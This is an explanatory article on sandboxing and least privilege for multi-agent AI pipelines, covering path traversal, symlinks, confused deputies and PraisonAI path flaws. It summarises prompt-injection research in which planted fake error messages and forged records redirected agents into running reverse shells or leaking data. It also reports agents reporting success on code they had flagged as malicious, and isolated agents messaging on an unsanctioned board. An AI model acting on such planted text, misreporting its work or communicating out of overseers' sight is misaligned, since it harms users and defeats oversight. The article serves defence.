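# Sandboxing and Least Privilege for AI Agents That Pass Files and Outputs to One Another

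## How a file path written by an agent becomes access to a file

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command. The model calls a tool, receives the result and calls another until the work is complete. Developers often divide longer jobs among several agents. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, decides which agent acts next and what it receives. When one agent passes text or files to another, this is called a hand-off.

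Some of the text that one agent hands to another ends up as a file path. For example, one agent proposes a name for a report and a later agent saves the report under that name, so text written by a model determines where on the disk the file is written. An outsider who can influence that text may also be able to influence which file is written. Two old ideas from computer security apply here. Sandboxing runs an agent in an environment that limits, from outside the agent, the files, network and programs it can reach. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

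For example, a company might use a short script, called the orchestrator, to run three agents in order. The Reader takes in documents from outside the company, such as web pages and PDFs from suppliers, and passes its notes to the Writer. The Writer drafts a report and proposes a file name. The Publisher receives both, saves the draft in the shared folder `/work/report`, and posts a copy on the company's website. To post the copy, it needs a token, a kind of password for programs, which is stored in the file `/work/keys/token`. Outsiders can't send anything directly to the Publisher and can only get documents in front of the Reader, two hand-offs earlier.

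### From a string to a file

Suppose the Writer proposes the name `summary.md`. The Publisher's file tool appends it to the folder's path and asks the operating system to open `/work/report/summary.md`. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel, the core of the operating system, splits this path at the slashes and looks up one part at a time, moving from one directory to the next.

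Because the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts at the root directory of the process that made the request. It looks there for `work`, then in `work` for `report`, and in `report` for `summary.md`. At each directory, it checks that the process has permission to search there, and stops with an error if not. The last component may not exist yet, since the program may be about to create it.

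A path without a leading slash starts from the process's current working directory. The same path can lead to different files for two processes if they have different working directories, root directories, or arrangements of mounted file systems.

The component `..` refers to the parent of the directory the kernel has reached while resolving a path. At the root, it refers to the root itself. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another path. When the kernel meets one in the middle of a path, it resolves the link's path first and continues from the resulting directory. It follows up to 40 links per path and fails if there are more. If the link is the last component, some calls act on the link itself and others on the file it points to. An ordinary request to open a file for reading or writing opens the file the link points to.

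Here is what happens to four names the Writer might propose.

| Proposed name | Path the Publisher's tool requests | File that opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `summary.md` | `/work/report/summary.md` | `/work/report/summary.md` |
| `/work/keys/token` | depends on how the tool joins folder and name | possibly `/work/keys/token` |
| `../keys/token` | `/work/report/../keys/token` | `/work/keys/token` |
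| `latest.md`, an existing symbolic link to `/work/keys/token` | `/work/report/latest.md` | `/work/keys/token` |

Whether the absolute path in the second row opens the token file depends on how the tool joins it to the folder. According to MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, Python's standard function for joining paths discards the folder when the name is itself an absolute path. A tool built on that function would open the token file, but one that joined the two strings with a slash would look for a folder called `work` inside `/work/report` and most likely find nothing.

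The path in the fourth row, `latest.md`, has no `..` and no leading slash, so its text looks as harmless as `summary.md`. The only difference is that `latest.md` is a link on the disk. Some person or process must have created that link first, but `/work/report` is a shared folder, and any process with permission to create entries in it can generally create a link.

Symbolic links also make it unsafe to simplify a path by editing its text. Suppose a path is `/work/report/archive/../summary.md`, and `archive` is a link to `/srv/old/reports`. The kernel follows the link first, then `..` takes it to the parent directory, `/srv/old`, so it opens `/srv/old/summary.md`. Removing `archive/..` from the text gives `/work/report/summary.md` instead. In this case, a program that approves the simplified path but passes on the original approves one file and opens another.

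A program needs to know the canonical path, which is the absolute path left after resolving every `.`, `..` and symbolic link. The program has to consult the file system to find this path, and the result can be out of date by the time it opens the file, because a link can change between the check and the opening (the race between check and use).

The kernel also checks the file's permissions against the identity of the process. According to Linux man-pages, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's owner, then its group IDs with the file's group, and applies one of three sets of permissions based on the result. A process with full superuser rights passes nearly all of these checks. The kernel does not consider who chose the path. The Publisher's process must be able to read `/work/keys/token` to post anything, so its request to read the file succeeds whether the path came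 from the developer's code or from a sentence in a supplier's PDF.

The harm depends on what the Publisher was about to do. If it was saving a draft and its account has permission to write to the token file, the draft replaces the token and posting stops working. If it was fetching last month's report to repost it, it posts the token on the website instead.

### Path traversal and link following

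The catalogue has a name for each half of the table. In path traversal, number 22, a program uses outside input to build a path that should stay below a certain folder, but fails to neutralise the parts of the input that lead elsewhere. The entry covers both relative paths containing `..` and absolute paths. According to MITRE, an attacker may be able to read or overwrite data, run code by overwriting a program or a library, or add an account by overwriting a password file.

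MITRE's *CWE-59* defines link following as opening a file by name without preventing that name from identifying a link to an unintended resource. The definition covers symbolic links, Windows shortcuts, and hard links, which are additional directory entries for the same file. A hard link doesn't redirect to another path, so the kernel has nothing to resolve and the canonical path looks legitimate. In one of the listed cases, a program checked for symbolic links but still let an attacker overwrite files through a hard link.

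Both weaknesses occur in archives, which matters for agents that pass each other zip files. An archive can contain links, or entries whose names point outside the folder where a program unpacks it. Security researchers call the resulting attack "Zip Slip". According to MITRE, the links in an archive passed one container management product's initial check because they pointed only to other entries in the same archive, but some of those entries were themselves links that pointed outside the archive.

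MITRE's catalogue entry for path traversal dates from 2006, and the weakness was still on the catalogue's list of the 25 most dangerous in 2025. MITRE now labels it "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning software, though this label is not a measured rate. In one listed example, a tool for managing language models accepted an unchecked identifier from an untrusted model registry and used it in a path. In another, an interface for text generation rejected names containing forbidden characters, but its list omitted the backslash, which separates folders on Windows, so attackers could delete files of their choice. Both were ordinary faults in the code around the model, and neither required the model to misbehave.

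When the acceptable files are known in advance, one remedy MITRE lists is for the program to accept a fixed identifier, such as a number, and look up the file name in its own table. The Writer would send "monthly report" and the Publisher's tool would supply the path, so no path written by an agent would need checking. This doesn't work well when agents have to create files that nobody anticipated, which is much of what people use agents for.

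### How an outsider comes to choose the name

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a screening system to approve it for interview. The system follows the text as a command instead of reading it as part of the document. In the pipeline, a PDF could similarly contain a sentence about where to save the report. The Reader copies the sentence into its notes, the Writer treats it as a requirement, and the Publisher receives a file name that none of the company's staff chose.

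The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker's text slips into a database query and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as part of the query. A language model, however, receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The article reviews the usual countermeasures (detecting attacks, training models to give instructions priority, marking which text is data) and finds that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing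 AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The term "confused deputy" comes from a short article about a compiler.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and give it the name of a file for optional debugging output. The company had also licensed the compiler to write to files in a system directory called SYSX, so that it could store statistics on its own use. The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed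 the name on, and because it was licensed to write in SYSX, the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler cannot refuse names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in SYSX either, because that directory name did not exist when the code was written and some people have legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The system's rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs when he last wrote them down.

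Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so there would be no file name to check.

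The Publisher is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own authority over the token, and it acts on requests from the Writer, which has no legitimate need for the token. When the Publisher saves a draft under the file name the Writer chose, it uses its full authority, because it has no way to limit that authority when it asks to open a file.

The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models, and nobody can make the model inside the Publisher reliably recognize whose wishes it is carrying out. But the tool that opens the file is ordinary code, so it can use something close to Hardy's cure. Linux lets a program open a folder once and use the resulting file handle, instead of a path, as the starting point for later requests. A handle on `/work/report` does not by itself stop a path containing `..` from leading outside the folder,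 so the kernel must also restrict path lookups to that folder. Neither measure depends on how well a model judges a sentence in a PDF.

### Least privilege and layers

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight principles for designing protection, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, and that if a system can provide firewalls between its parts, designers can use the principle to decide where to put them. The military rule of "need to know" is an example of least privilege.

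Under this principle, the pipeline's Reader can access incoming documents and a place for its notes, but not `/work/report` or `/work/keys`. The Writer gets the notes and a drafts folder. The Publisher gets the finished drafts, the shared folder and its token. One could also split the Publisher into two programs, one that saves files without access to the token and another that posts them. A bad file name would then reach a process that cannot open the token file.

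File permissions can separate agents only if the operating system can tell the agents apart. The kernel checks the user ID of a process, so three agents that run under one account can access the same files, even if their prompts give them different roles. MITRE therefore recommends isolated accounts with limited privileges, each for a single task.

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles apply here. Fail-safe defaults means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They favored this because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal. The backslash missing from the text-generation interface was a mistake of the second kind. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that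 save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. They did not present any of the eight principles as an absolute rule, but saw a violation as a sign of potential trouble and a reason to review the design again.

Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not expose everything. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They argue that hardening the model is worthwhile but rarely enough, and that a robust system also has deterministic enforcement points at several levels, from the operating system up to the application. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), the NCSC advises assuming that an attacker can override the model's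 instructions and using safeguards outside the model to limit the damage. The layers must fail for different reasons, since two checks that both examine the text of a path will both pass `latest.md`.

### Where agents strain these ideas

Hardy's compiler wrote files at a limited number of places in its code, and a patient programmer could find them all, though the work was tedious. An agent has no comparable set of places to check, because the model composes the path at run time from the task, the earlier conversation and whatever the agent has just read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how this affects access rules. The developer of a phone app can state which permissions it needs, and others can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check such a list against, and the user who types the request may know nothing about security.

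Their example is a browser agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their projects. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text from the page that an attacker may have written. Starting afresh would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. In the three-agent pipeline the roles stay fixed, so a developer can set many of the permissions in advance, which is a good reason to divide work among specialised agents. That reason no longer applies when the orchestrator is itself a model that creates new roles and tasks as it runs.

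The failure to separate data from instructions is also a broader problem than the term "prompt injection" suggests. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a model never obeyed instructions found in a document, the document could still corrupt the arguments the model passes to its tools, because the model's output reflects the data it acts on. For example, a PDF might have a title that is also a valid path. If the Writer is asked for a descriptive file name and reuses the title, it has done a reasonable job and followed no hidden instruction, but the Publisher receives a name that leads out of its folder. A detector that looks for commands in documents would miss this, so a defense has to check the path or, better, the file.

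A low failure rate is also weak evidence that files are secure. The same paper argues that if a model refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1% and exploit them.

The last difficulty, which would be the easiest to fix, is that developers typically give an agent uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, that began with a seemingly harmless ticket in the task tracker Jira. The ticket led the agent to leak secrets from the code repository or even personal files from the user's machine, such as Amazon cloud credentials. The attack worked only where the developer had switched off human approval prompts, but the agent could read the credentials all along, even though its task concerned a single ticket. As a defence,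 they suggest file system permissions that confine the agent to the repositories or directories it is working on.

Access control can only allow or deny access to a file, so even a perfect set of permissions cannot control what an agent does with a file it needs to read. In the paper's example, a coding agent needs an API key to upload a software package. It should use the key only for that upload, but a permission to read the file cannot express that restriction. The same limit applies to the Publisher, which has to read its token every time it posts a report.

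## Experiments in which one agent's output redirected the others

A supplier's PDF can cause harm through the Publisher only if the agents in between pass its text along and the Publisher acts on it. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether this happens in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source multi-agent frameworks. They kept the frameworks close to their default settings and made an everyday request, such as showing the contents of a file or a web page. The attacker had written the file or page and had no other access to the system.

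### Hijacking three frameworks in 2025

AutoGen's default team had an orchestrator and separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The researchers tried three orchestrators with this team. Magentic-One and Selector use a model to choose which agent acts next, and Magentic-One also keeps a running record of the task. Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. CrewAI and MetaGPT each ran with one orchestrator. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, but the Gemini models did not work in CrewAI.

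An attack succeeded if the system tried to run the attacker's program, usually a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The researchers worded the planted text in three ways and the user's request in two, and ran each combination ten times, so each pairing of orchestrator and model had 60 runs per type of input. The table gives the success rate first for a malicious local file, then for a web page that led the system to download one.

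| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% / 58% | 35% / 88% | 97% / 88% | 3% / 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% / 65% | 70% / 98% | 70% / 78% | 20% / 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 87% / 73% | 68% / 100% | 77% / 73% | 0% / 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 68% / 62% | 48% / 43% | not tested | not tested |
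| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 8% / 90% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report a range of 45% to 64% for web pages, averaged over models, but their results for individual models average between 67% and 77% for the three AutoGen orchestrators. They seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for files and web pages.

They also tried two other kinds of web page on AutoGen. When a single page held both the misleading text and the program, the attack worked in 0% to 37% of runs, depending on the model and orchestrator. When the text appeared only in a screenshot, it worked in 0% to 65%.

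### Why a false error report worked

For comparison, the researchers tried three prompt injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs wherever the team tested them. When the user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. But the same model ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of the web page runs.

Triedman and colleagues' attack is prompt injection in the broad sense of hidden instructions that an agent follows, although they class it as something else. Their comparison is therefore between two ways of wording an injection. Their baseline of three stock templates is also fairly weak, because a determined attacker would adapt the wording to the target.

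Agents in these systems return both the content they were asked for and metadata about how the work is going, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what happens next. The planted text imitated an error message and named a remedy that involved running the file, and the file-reading agent passed this on accurately. The orchestrator received what looked like a report from one of its own agents and found a way around the error, which is what makes such systems useful. It could not tell from the text whether the agent had written the report or copied it from the file. The researchers call this a confused deputy problem, with the reading agent in the position of Hardy's compiler.

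Calling agents in a fixed order does not remove the problem. The Round-Robin orchestrator did not select which agent acted next, but the agent that ran code still got its turn with the misleading text in the conversation.

Refusals did not reliably stop the attack either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell with a comment warning against running it, and the code-execution agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into its output, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. One agent's refusal does not stop the others, and an orchestrator can treat it as just another failed step. A warning has no effect unless it reaches the agent that decides what to do next.

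A sandbox around the whole system limits this kind of attack but leaves the files inside exposed. On CrewAI, the researchers replaced the reverse shell with instructions to collect and send out personal data that the agents could already access. This worked in 23% to 65% of runs that began with a local file and 3% to 27% of those that began with a web page, depending on which models ran the agents.

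### What changed with newer models

All four models in those experiments are old, and later results are more mixed. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models, mostly from 2025, would install malware. Seventeen did so when the user asked, 15 when the request was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Llama 4 did so only when the request came from another agent. A model counted as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 runs, so these figures are not success rates per attempt. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the calling agent sent, which made it likely to comply.

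Whether the attack worked through another agent depended on the tool. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. When the request came from another agent, the receiving model passed only the computer's address to the tool, so the attack failed. It still worked when the malicious text came from the user or a document. With a tool built on a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three models again.

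Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, studied data theft rather than code execution. Their system had an orchestrator, an agent that queried a staff database and an agent that sent email. Ordinary users could not reach the database's private table, even through the agents. The attacker therefore planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question. If the attack worked, the database agent fetched the private records and the orchestrator had the email agent send them out.

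GPT-4.1-mini leaked the records about once in every four to nine queries, and GPT-4.1 about once in every 17 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them in this arrangement. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, the records leaked once in every six to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text the stronger model received did not look suspicious. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, the attack failed in most settings and needed at least 84 queries in the rest.

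In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found a similar pattern with more recent models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They planted forged records in a store of files and asked questions whose true answers were still in the store. One forgery was a note in which a supposed senior archivist corrected the original. When Claude Opus 5 read the store itself, it accepted the forged answer on one of 180 questions. It accepted 20 when it had to delegate the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and none when a second copy of Opus 5 did the reading. In Codex, the corresponding figures were zero, 44 and one.

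A set of five forged documents raised the number of wrong answers in Claude Code from one to 75. Opus 5 had noticed in all 180 runs that the forgery lacked the usual note of its origin, but only 96 of Haiku's summaries mentioned this. Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers, not file access, and their setup forced the orchestrator to delegate. The effect also depended on the type of forgery. A notice claiming to replace the original record fooled Codex's stronger model in 172 of 180 runs without any delegation. The attack did not work in a code repository, where one search was enough to check the claim.

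Explicit instructions to the reading agent failed in every test. That is an improvement on most of the models in the earlier tests, but the Writer can still copy a harmful file name into its output, just as Haiku copied a forged fact into its summary.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show how text can become an instruction when one agent passes it to another. They built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2 and gave each one a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans its actions. The orchestrator asked one agent for a list of job applicants, summarised it, and put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an instruction planted in the applicant data, and emailed the data to an outsider. The other two agents' plans had not changed. In the wider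 benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded across five models without such a defence.

These rates don't form a trend, because the researchers measured different harms in different systems and none of them repeated the 2025 code-execution test on the strongest models of 2026. Better models do resist blunt orders more often. But if a cheaper model reads the material, the orchestrator can judge only that model's account of it.

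### What a redirected pipeline can reach

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the tools available to a multi-agent system as every tool that at least one of its agents has. The same definition can apply to files. Suppose the company's pipeline has 40 incoming documents, 10 files of notes, 4 drafts, 60 files in `/work/report` and one token, and each agent can access only what its task needs.

| Agent | Files it can open | Number |
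| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | 40 incoming documents, 10 notes | 50 |
| Writer | 10 notes, 4 drafts | 14 |
| Publisher | 4 drafts, 60 reports, 1 token | 65 |
| All three, counting each file once | everything above | 115 |

The three counts add up to 129, but the notes and drafts are each counted twice, so there are 115 distinct files. An attacker who takes control of the Reader gains access to 50 of them. If the Writer and the Publisher follow any instructions in the Reader's output, the attacker can reach all 115, including the token, without violating any file permissions. An attacker who controls only the Writer can reach 75, the union of the Writer's files and the Publisher's.

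The count doesn't include what the agents can do together. The Reader can open the incoming documents but not publish them, while the Publisher can publish documents but not open the incoming ones. If all three obey, the Reader copies a confidential document into its notes, the Writer puts it in the draft and the Publisher posts it on the website. The attack on the staff database worked this way, and the permissions of a single agent's tools can combine similarly.

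Dividing the work further does not shrink the combined set of files an attacker can reach. If the company splits the Publisher into one program that saves files and another that posts them, the attacker can still reach all 115 files as long as both programs contain models that follow instructions in what they receive.

All of this assumes that the agents obey, so 115 is an upper limit. In the experiments, agents often ignored the planted text, and an attack on the Publisher through the Reader's output needs two more agents to obey it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents, and injections in messages between agents worked in 31% of attempts. They used older models and reported the worst result of three. If each hand-off in the pipeline failed independently at that rate, an instruction would get through both hand-offs about 10% of the time.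 However, an attacker can send more than one PDF. Naik and colleagues note that even one success in 500 queries could mean a leak within five days at a company of 100 people.

Restricting agents' tools reduces the harm more dependably. When Paul and Nandy limited each agent to the tools its role required, messages between agents still redirected the recipient 31% of the time, but the restriction blocked every case of privilege escalation they had seen. The Publisher can save and post files but has no tool for running programs, so it cannot run one even if it follows every instruction it receives.

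The company can also narrow what passes between the agents by replacing the Publisher's model with an ordinary program that saves each draft under a name from its own table and posts it. Nothing in the draft could then direct the program to another file. The attacker could reach the 54 files open to the Reader and the Writer, plus the one report the program was about to write, for a total of 55 instead of 115. A confidential document could still end up in the text of that report, because the program has to pass the draft along.

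These counts cover only the hand-offs the company designed, and agents may have other ways to reach each other. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, an article on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the company's pipeline, any folder that one agent can write to and another can read is a channel between them, whether or not it appears in the design. If the Reader had write access to `/work/report`, it could leave a file or symbolic link there for the Publisher, bypassing the Writer.

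## PraisonAI: a multi-agent framework that built paths from supplied names

In the company's pipeline, the Publisher's tool builds a path from a name that another agent supplied. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, did the same in several places. According to Snyk's *Arbitrary File Upload Affecting praisonai package* (2026), PraisonAI combines its own agents with AutoGen and CrewAI, two of the frameworks in the 2025 hijacking experiments, and lets developers set up a team with little code. Starting in April 2026, researchers reported a series of path flaws in the framework. Their reports show why each check failed and, in some cases, what replaced it.

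### Four fields that became paths

PraisonAI's Action Orchestrator carries out a plan step by step. Each step that creates or edits a file has a target that names the file. According to Corgea's *PraisonAI Vulnerable to Arbitrary File Write / Path Traversal in Action Orchestrator*, the code joined this target to the workspace folder's path without checking that the result was still inside the folder. A target containing `..` could therefore lead to any file the process had permission to write. Averlon's *CVE-2026-39305* lists a compromised agent and an outside attacker as possible sources of such a target.

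The framework's general file tools, which take a path as an argument, did check that path, but the check had a fault. A component called MultiAgentMonitor put each agent's ID into the path of a file about that agent. FileMemory, which stores what an agent remembers about a user, put the user's ID into the path of a folder.

| Field | CVE number | Affected versions | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
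| Action's target | CVE-2026-39305 | `praisonai` before 4.5.113 | 9.0 |
| Tool's file argument | CVE-2026-35615 | `praisonai` before 4.5.113 | 9.2 |
| Agent's ID | CVE-2026-56078 | `praisonaiagents` before 1.5.115 | 6.5 or 8.8 |
| Memory user ID | CVE-2026-55527 | `praisonaiagents` before 1.6.58 | 7.1 |

CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws. The severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The 9.2 comes from version 4.0 and the scores for the two IDs come from version 3.1, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

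PraisonAI comes as two Python packages, `praisonai` and `praisonaiagents`, with different version numbers, and the public records mix them up. The text of MITRE's *CVE-2026-39305* (2026) puts the fix for the target flaw in 1.5.113, but the record lists everything below 4.5.113 as affected. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-35615* (2026) has the same mismatch for the file argument. The lower number probably belongs to the matching release of `praisonaiagents`.

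OSV's *GHSA-693f-pf34-72c5* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, applies version 1.5.113 to the `praisonai` package, so its list of affected versions ends at 1.0.11. A scanner that relied on this list would not flag `praisonai` 4.5.112, which falls within Lutra Security's affected range.

The two scores for the agent ID flaw differ instead in the harms they count. OSV's *GHSA-766v-q9x3-g744* (2026) gives 6.5, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-56078* (2026) gives 8.8, from a record by the security company VulnCheck. Both assume an attacker who works over the network with limited privileges, and both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Only the 8.8 counts harm from changed files and disrupted service, and it rates both as high. The higher score fits the description better, because the advisory that gives 6.5 also warns that an attacker can overwrite files. GitHub had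 a separate entry with the 8.8 score, but Corgea reports that it was withdrawn as a duplicate of the 6.5 entry.

MultiAgentMonitor was in the project's `examples` folder, so the flaw mattered mainly to developers who ran or copied the example. Neither score reflects this. Upgrading the package does not fix copies in developers' own projects.

The memory user ID passed through more steps before reaching the file system. CraftedSignal's *Arbitrary File Write Vulnerability in PraisonAI Agents* (2026) traces it from a job manifest, a file that describes the agents to run. The service read the memory settings from the manifest and passed the user ID to FileMemory, which joined the ID to its base folder, created any missing folders and wrote files such as `short_term.json` there.

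CraftedSignal warns that an attacker could overwrite startup scripts and scheduled tasks, but this seems harder than CraftedSignal suggests, because the attacker chose the folder while FileMemory appears to have chosen the file names. Another user's memory folder is a more plausible target because it holds files with those same names. According to PraisonAI's documentation, the framework automatically inserts memory into conversations, so anyone who can overwrite a user's memory can put text in front of that user's agent.

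### A check that ran too late and named no folder

The file tools passed each path to a function called `_validate_path`. According to OSV, the function first normalised the path, removing each `..` together with the folder name before it. It then searched the result for `..` and refused the path if it found one. Otherwise it returned the absolute path for the tool to open.

Suppose the Publisher runs in `/work/report` and receives three paths that all lead to its token. The last column applies the advisory's proposed fix, which is to search each path's original text before simplifying it.

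| Path supplied | After normalisation | Original check | Proposed fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `../keys/token` | `../keys/token` | refuses | refuses |
| `/work/report/../keys/token` | `/work/keys/token` | allows | refuses |
| `/work/keys/token` | `/work/keys/token` | allows | allows |

Normalisation removes `report/..` from `/work/report/../keys/token`, so the search that follows finds no `..`. In `../keys/token`, however, the `..` has no folder name before it, so normalisation leaves it in place and the search finds it. The advisory's claim that the check always passes is therefore slightly too strong.

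The proposed fix refuses that path but still allows `/work/keys/token`, which doesn't contain `..`. Canonical paths have no `..` components, so moving the search doesn't protect any file from someone who knows its location. Both versions also refuse some harmless names, such as `notes..final.md`, because they search for two dots anywhere in the text.

The function received only a path, with no permitted folder to check it against, so it had no basis for treating `/work/keys/token` differently from `/work/report/summary.md`. It also did not resolve symbolic links, according to the advisory, so a link such as `latest.md` would have passed both versions of the check.

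PraisonAI's developers went further than the advisory proposed. Averlon's *GHSA-29w3-p9w9-wc47*, which concerns a different tool, describes PraisonAI's repaired function for comparison. The function refuses `..` in the original text, resolves symbolic links and then checks that the result is inside the workspace. With `/work/report` as the workspace, it would refuse all three paths in the table, as well as `latest.md`.

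The result still depends on the choice of folder. If the developer sets no workspace, the file tools use the process's current folder, according to PraisonAI's documentation. If the company started the Publisher in `/work`, the repaired function would allow `/work/keys/token` because it would be inside the permitted folder.

### Two agent IDs that become one name

The advisory on agent IDs describes a second flaw in the same example file. A component called MultiAgentLedger kept each agent's conversation history and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It filed these records by agent ID and created a ledger only if the ID was new. An agent that registered under an existing ID therefore received the other agent's system prompt and conversation history.

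OSV's entry includes a suggested fix for the path flaw. The code deletes every `../` from the ID, keeps only the last component of what remains, and joins it to the base folder. It then checks that the resulting path begins with the text of the base folder's path, but a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the base folder's name can also pass this check.

Suppose the company runs a separate Reader for each of two suppliers and puts the supplier's name in the agent's ID.

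| Agent ID | Name after the repair | Where the record goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `acme/reader` | `reader` | file `reader` in the base folder |
| `birch/reader` | `reader` | the same file |
| `../../reader` | `reader` | the same file |
| `reader/` | empty | the path of the base folder itself |

None of these IDs leads outside the base folder, so the repair stops traversal. But three different agents now share one file, the same kind of sharing that the advisory reports for the ledger. An attacker who wants another agent's records no longer needs to register the same ID, because any ID that the repair shortens to the same name will work.

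The advisory's fix for the ledger is to reject duplicate IDs when agents register. That would not prevent this collision, because the three IDs differ at registration and become identical only when the monitor builds a path. The company could check for duplicates after shortening the IDs, but then the second supplier's Reader could not register.

The advisory also suggests replacing every character in the ID except letters, digits and a few safe characters such as underscores. That can merge names too, since `acme-eu` and `acme.eu` could both become `acme_eu`. Rejecting an ID with forbidden characters is safer than rewriting it, because different IDs that pass the test stay different. But Windows and macOS by default treat `Reader` and `reader` as the same file name, so the test must also account for upper and lower case.

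The same question arises for the memory flaw. The CVE description, which HOL reproduces in its public vulnerability feed, states only that the fix "sanitizes" the user ID before building the path. If the fix deletes or replaces characters, two users could end up sharing a memory folder. Rejecting unsuitable IDs would avoid that collision.

### Random identifiers and a table of names

A program can store records about an agent without putting the agent's ID or the user's ID in a path. When the company's script registers an agent, it can generate a random identifier, save it in a table beside the agent's display name, and use it to name the agent's record files. For example, `acme/reader` might get `a41f09c2` and `birch/reader` might get `7d03be58`, though real identifiers should be longer. A display name can then contain slashes or `..` without harm, because the script only compares it with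 entries in the table.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3499* (2026) recommends much the same for a later PraisonAI flaw. It advises developers to prefer server-generated identifiers that carry no meaning, and to check that the final path is inside the base folder. The check would still help if a programmer later put another supplied value into the path.

A table of names does not control which agent may read which record. The tools in that advisory took the agent's ID as an argument, so the model chose whose conversation histories and terminal logs to request. If the company's script looked up any display name it received, the Reader for Acme could request `birch/reader` and get the other supplier's history. The script would then be a confused deputy, even though every path was correct. The script already has the calling agent's identity, so it can fill in the identifier itself, and the tool does not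 need the argument.

This approach suits the two IDs, but an action's target and a file tool's argument have to name files. When the Writer proposes a name for a new report, the script can store the report under a random identifier and show the proposed name as its title. An agent that edits existing source code needs real paths because the files refer to each other by name, so the tool still has to check each path against a permitted folder.

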